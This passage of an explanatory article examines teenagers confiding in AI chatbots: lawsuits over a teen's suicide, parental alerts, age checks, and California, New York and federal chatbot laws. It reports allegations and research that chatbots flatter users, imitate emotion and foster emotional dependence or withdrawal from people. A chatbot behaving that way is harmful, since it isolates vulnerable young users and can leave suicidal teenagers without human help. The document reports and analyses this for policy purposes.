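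This also shows the limits of testing a chatbot by sending it one alarming message and grading the reply. ChatGPT would have passed such a test each time it told Raine to seek help. To test for the kind of failure his parents allege, researchers would have to pose as a teenager over many conversations and judge the whole exchange, including whether the replies encouraged the teenager to turn to other people or to withdraw from them.

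The case also raises a privacy concern, since a teenager who confides in a chatbot is unlikely to expect lawyers to read the conversation. To defend itself, OpenAI described in a court filing what Raine had told ChatGPT about his own history. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company acknowledged that such cases involve private information and said it would handle them with care.

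A family made similar allegations in an earlier lawsuit against Character.AI, filed in the autumn of 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote as free speech. The judge rejected that argument and allowed most of the family's claims to go forward, Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused any harm.

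The number of lawsuits against OpenAI has since grown quickly. Eight states sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse it of falsely telling parents that ChatGPT was safe, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had already helped bring a dozen private suits and added four more that day. One of the new suits is over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California's courts have grouped many of these private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

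A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, so these cases establish little yet about what ChatGPT did. They also can't show how common such deaths are. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million, and some of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots didn't exist. But families can sue only if they find the conversations, so the lawsuits may reflect a small part of the harm.

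OpenAI's alerts to parents are meant to prompt a parent to step in, but they work only if the teenager and parent have linked their accounts. The teenager can unlink them at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, OpenAI was still working out when to contact the emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

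### The risks of telling a person, or nobody

The alternatives to a chatbot can be dangerous too. For the girl who is afraid of her parents, the worst outcome of telling ChatGPT is probably that a stranger reads an anonymous message. If she tells a friend and her parents find out, they might punish her, cut her off from her girlfriend or throw her out. That risk depends on her parents, whom she knows better than any researcher does.

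Friends also give bad advice or only praise, as the girl in Liem's interviews found. A friend who hears about suicidal thoughts may promise to keep them secret, which can be as dangerous as a chatbot that fails to alert anyone. Adults sometimes dismiss a problem when a young person mentions it. That may be why Surgo Health found more use of AI for mental health among young people whose caregivers had not supported them. Some of them had already confided in a person, and it had gone badly.

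Others would have told nobody, since most of those who used AI this way had no one they trusted to confide in. For them, talking to a chatbot may have been better than staying silent, which can leave a problem such as depression untreated for years. The rest may have had someone to tell, and they could have been worse off if a chatbot took that person's place.

Neugnot-Cerioli thinks the case for AI is strongest for teenagers who are isolated, socially anxious or without an adult they trust. It can help them find information, put a worry into words and rehearse a difficult conversation. The specialists she consulted had more confidence in tools with a clear purpose than in open-ended companionship.

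That suggests a chatbot may be the best option in several situations. A girl with an embarrassing question about her body may need only an answer. She should still check anything important, since OpenAI warns users not to rely on ChatGPT for facts. A boy who has received a sexual message from an adult online may need help working out how to tell his mother. Someone who can't sleep before an exam may just want to calm down at four in the morning, when waking a friend would be unkind. A teenager who can't safely talk at home may be better off typing to a chatbot than saying nothing, particularly in a temporary chat without names.

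A chatbot is a poorer choice after a quarrel with a friend, because it gets only one side and may simply agree. Asking it to describe the quarrel from the friend's point of view might help, though Cheng and colleagues did not test that.

A chatbot is the wrong choice as the only confidant for anyone thinking about suicide. Teenagers who can't face telling someone they know can still contact a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, by phone or text. The person who answers doesn't know their classmates or their parents, and can get help to them if they are in immediate danger.

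## What parents, schools, companies and lawmakers have done

In the Rithm survey, 61% of young people said their parents rarely or never talk to them about AI, and 53% said the same of teachers. According to The 74, when adults do raise the subject, they almost always talk about cheating, plagiarism and citing sources, and rarely about relationships.

The figure for teachers may be too high, since the sample goes up to age 24 and a 23-year-old with a job may have no teachers. But adults probably discuss confiding in AI even less often than the figures suggest. Many of the 39% whose parents talk about AI more often may have heard about it only in connection with homework.

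### What to ask at home

Rajesh thinks adults should ask directly whether a young person uses AI to process emotions, rehearse hard conversations or get support when struggling. Asking shows that the adult knows people do this and won't "freak out", which he considers necessary for an honest conversation. Culver recommends curiosity instead of judgement, because young people tell the researchers that they are "navigating it alone". She compares the problem to students letting AI do the hard part of learning. Someone who lets it do the hard part of friendship may be just as badly prepared when a real friend is difficult.

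This is sensible advice, but The 74's story doesn't mention any test of it. Surgo Health's finding about young people with unsupportive caregivers suggests that a parent's reaction matters, though it is only a correlation. Researchers could test the advice by asking half of a group of parents, chosen at random, to have the conversation, then asking all the teenagers a few months later whom they had turned to.

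Asking about AI use also doesn't address a child's feeling of being a burden. A boy who talks to ChatGPT because he thinks his mother is tired of hearing about his ex may answer her questions politely and keep using it. She might help more by telling him she doesn't mind hearing about his ex again.

Other organisations are still preparing advice for families. In New Zealand, the online safety organisation Netsafe surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, the same age range as the Rithm survey. Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) presents the results as groundwork for resources for young people and their whānau (extended family).

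### What schools can do, and what they may ask

AI lessons, which Freeland Fisher considers insufficient, can teach students that chatbots tend to flatter, but knowing this may not protect them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed people even when they thought an AI had written it. Lessons might help more if students practised something specific, such as asking a chatbot how the other person in a quarrel would describe what happened.

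Schools can also tell students more clearly how to get counselling, since some of the young people in Surgo Health's survey who turned to AI didn't know counselling was available to them. This costs little if counsellors have time for the extra students.

A federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, makes it harder to measure whether students have someone to turn to, as Freeland Fisher proposes. A school needs a parent's written consent before it requires a student to take a survey that is funded by the US Department of Education and asks about certain subjects, including mental or psychological problems and critical judgements of close family members. For surveys with other funding, schools generally have to notify parents and let them opt their children out.

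Schools can probably ask "Is there an adult at school you could go to with a problem?" without difficulty. "How often do you feel like a burden?" is closer to a mental health question, and "Can you be yourself with your parents?" might prompt students to criticize their families. The questions that best predicted dependent use in the Rithm survey may therefore be the hardest for a school to ask. Some of the students with the least support at home could also be missing from the results, because their parents didn't return the form.

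Schools must also decide whether to make their surveys anonymous. Students are more likely to admit to feeling like a burden on an anonymous form, but a counsellor can't then follow up with them. Anonymous results could still show that ninth graders are doing worse than tenth graders, or that one school needs more counsellors.

### What companies have built

A company has to know which users are minors before it can protect them, and teenagers can lie about their age. A model that estimates age from behaviour, like OpenAI's, sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the model correctly identifies 90% of the minors and 95% of the adults. It would give 10 minors the adult version and 45 adults the version for minors, so a third of the 135 people it treated as minors would be adults. A more cautious model would miss fewer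 minors but restrict more adults, who would then have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document.

A California law takes another approach, requiring app developers to request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. In *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen expected this to become one of the main ways of deciding when protections for children apply. This method saves each company from collecting documents, but a teenager with a parent's old phone may appear to be an adult.

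OpenAI's parental controls require a parent and teenager to link their accounts. Families that already talk openly are probably the most likely to do this. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT because she can't talk to her parents has little reason to accept their invitation to link accounts, so the controls may miss many of the young people who depend on AI most.

Distress alerts depend on the same link, and the company also has to decide how serious the danger must be before it contacts a parent. If it alerts parents too readily, it will frighten families over a dark joke, and teenagers will learn to hide what they feel from the chatbot too. If it waits for clear evidence, an alert may come too late.

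Character.AI has gone further by limiting companion chatbots for minors, as the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) acknowledges. The measure removes the product instead of supervising its use, so it doesn't rely on parents. But it does rely on age checks, and it covers only one company, so a 15-year-old who loses a favourite character can ask another company's chatbot to play the same part.

### California's two laws

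California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. According to ZwillGen, the law defines them as AI that can give human-like responses, meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT could fit that definition, even if its maker sells it as an assistant.

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding when any user expresses suicidal thoughts. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this periodically, suggest breaks and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reported that James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" after what he described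 as industry pressure.

The reminders that a chatbot isn't a person are probably the weakest part, because they don't change how it feels to talk to one. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that many teenagers can know a chatbot isn't a person and still feel that it is someone. She cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with AI felt like talking to a friend.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that autumn. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but objected to effectively banning minors from using the technology. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

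Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Newsom also approved a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, limits minors to one hour in a single session and two hours a day. Chatbots must not carry memories from one conversation to the next by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17, or send push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from:

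- expressing romantic interest in a child;
- claiming to have feelings or a special understanding of the child;
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support;
- praising the child out of all proportion;
- discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety problem.

Several of these rules address the reasons young people gave for confiding in AI, such as feeling understood. The time limits are less precise. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a girl who has spent two hours on ChatGPT can switch to Gemini. Time spent on homework also counts, so she could use up her limit on a history essay and be unable to ask ChatGPT for help with a panic attack that night.

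When a company decides that a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute requires it to either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to contact a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead.

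That condition could protect a girl whose parents might throw her out for being gay, but the company has to judge the risk from what she has typed. The statute also requires companies to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. This warning is fair to the children, but it may make some of them less willing to mention suicide. After notifying a parent, the company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

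Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could therefore cost $500 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so small companion apps may go without an audit for years.

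The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, California will have weaker protections for minors in the first half of 2027 than it has now, although the suicide procedure will remain in force throughout.

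### New York's list of banned features

New York already had a law on AI companions, passed in 2025, that requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis centre. It also requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, as WSHU (2025) reported. Someone who confides in a chatbot for 20 minutes at night won't talk long enough to see that reminder.

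The state's new law is much broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, which includes most general chatbots. It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a school's AI maths tutor that will also discuss a breakup would have to comply.

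The law bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors. For example, a chatbot may not suggest to them that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship, give personal opinions, flatter them or ask unprompted questions about emotions. Companies must check ages before offering these features to anyone, so an adult who won't verify their age gets the version for minors. Users can declare that they are under 18, but they can't establish that they are adults just by saying so.

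One of the bans in New York's law could make chatbots less safe. It bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. This makes it harder for a chatbot to act like an old friend. But if a boy mentions suicide on Monday and says on Thursday that he has given away his guitar, the chatbot could not use Monday's message when responding to Thursday's. California's law exempts information needed for a child's safety. New York's has no such exemption, though the attorney general can issue regulations that might clarify the point.

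In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says it is unclear how to tell ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour. A chatbot's "Good question" might count as flattery. The attorney general could use a measure from research, such as how often a chatbot sides with people whom human judges consider to be in the wrong. Without such a standard, companies may have to guess what is banned, and they face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

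The laws compare as follows, along with the main federal bill.

| Measure | Chatbots covered | Main rule for minors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Those able to sustain a relationship | Disclosure, breaks, no sexual material | In force |
| California, SB 1119 | The same | Time limits and a list of barred behaviour | Signed; most duties start July 2027 |
| New York, S. 9051-B | Nearly all that hold an ongoing conversation | Twelve banned features | Signed; starts January 2027 |
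| Federal GUARD Act | AI companions | No access | Cleared a Senate committee in April |

LaCasse reports that twelve states had passed some kind of law on consumer chatbots by July. The rules for minors protect people under 18, but the Rithm survey covers ages 13 to 24. The 24-year-old who went back to AI because people were tired of his complaint would get almost none of these protections.

### Congress, federal regulators and other countries

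The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 30 April 2026, is the clearest attempt at a national ban. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors*.

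Other senators have proposed regulating the products instead. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set requirements for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require safeguards for parents and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

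In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. States were still acting without federal legislation when Hochul signed New York's law at the end of October.

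In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into the risks chatbots pose to children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their products. The agency can use such orders to get information that outside researchers can't, but the orders aren't accusations of lawbreaking and don't require companies to change anything.

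Regulators elsewhere have relied on broader laws. Italy's data protection authority announced in May 2025 that it had fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million, partly because Replika had no effective age check. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. These measures deal with privacy and harmful content, and have less bearing on inoffensive conversations that gradually take the place of a friend.

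### Banning companions or redesigning them

Common Sense Media wants to keep minors off AI companions altogether. The Digital Wellness Lab takes a similar position for now. Its *Recommendations for Industry* advises companies that agents designed to form emotional bonds "should not yet be made available to young audiences". The word "yet" suggests that companies should hold companions back until somebody shows they are safe, rather than offer them to 14-year-olds until somebody proves harm. Since the harm may take ten years to appear, waiting for proof could mean that a whole generation grows up with them first.

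Another argument for a ban is that the character cluster had the most high-risk use in the Rithm survey, though the characters may not have caused it. A ban is also easier to check than a rule about flattery, because an inspector only has to see whether a 14-year-old can open an account.

Neugnot-Cerioli argues for regulating how a chatbot behaves, whatever kind of product it is. Her synthesis draws on a two-day workshop where people from industry, child safety organisations and universities wrote possible chatbot replies to teenagers. In one exercise, a girl has fought with a best friend who is jealous of her other friends. The exercise has two replies, and both advise her to talk calmly and set a boundary. In the cooler reply, the chatbot suggests turning to a trusted adult if she gets stuck. In the warmer one, it claims to have gone through the same thing at her age and asks her to report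 back so they can plan her next message together. The participants considered the warmer reply riskier, even though the advice was equally good.

The workshop agreed on seven limits for users under 18. Chatbots should not:

- be sexual or romantic;
- encourage exclusivity or over-reliance;
- blur the fact that they aren't human;
- agree with everything;
- give bold advice when they know little about the situation;
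- handle subjects such as self-harm without directing the user to people who can help;
- use tricks to keep users from leaving.

Two experiments that Neugnot-Cerioli cites suggest that design changes can work. In one, high school students practised maths with GPT-4. Those with a standard chatbot did worse once they lost access to it, but a version that gave hints largely avoided the problem. In the other, adults became more attached over four weeks to more companion-like AI. Neither experiment shows that a less warm chatbot improves teenagers' friendships. The seven limits are expert judgement, and the workshop didn't test them on real products or follow any teenagers.

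The main objection to banning AI companions is that many young people confide in general chatbots. Neugnot-Cerioli cites figures showing that 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, more than use any other general chatbot. A ban on apps such as Replika would do little about the 18% in the Rithm survey who mainly use AI for support. It might also send some users of AI characters to ChatGPT, which they could ask to play the same character.

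Supporters of a ban can reply that it is still worth removing the products most likely to cause attachment, even if others remain. They can also widen the definition to include any chatbot capable of a relationship, but the ban would then take away homework help too, which is close to the reason Newsom gave for his veto. New York chose to ban the unsafe features and leave minors the rest of the chatbot. Common Sense Media supported that bill in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), so it evidently doesn't see a ban on companion apps as the only solution.

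Rules on features can still lead companies to exclude minors. The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, warned in its statement *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the state's law would effectively shut minors out of general and educational tools. The law doesn't require this, but a company might find it cheaper than redesigning its chatbot. California's law creates a similar incentive, because a company that excludes children avoids the risk assessments, audits and time limits. A large company with millions of teenage users will probably redesign its chatbot, but a small one may turn teenagers away, including those who have nobody else to talk to.

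The seven limits would remove much of what Common Sense Media wants to ban, because a version of Replika that could not be romantic, claim feelings or encourage reliance would hardly be a companion any more. The two sides still differ over milder cases, such as a 16-year-old who acts out adventures with a character from a fantasy novel and tells it about her day. Participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop could not agree on whether characters like that should follow the same rules as other chatbots, or on how much warmth is too much.
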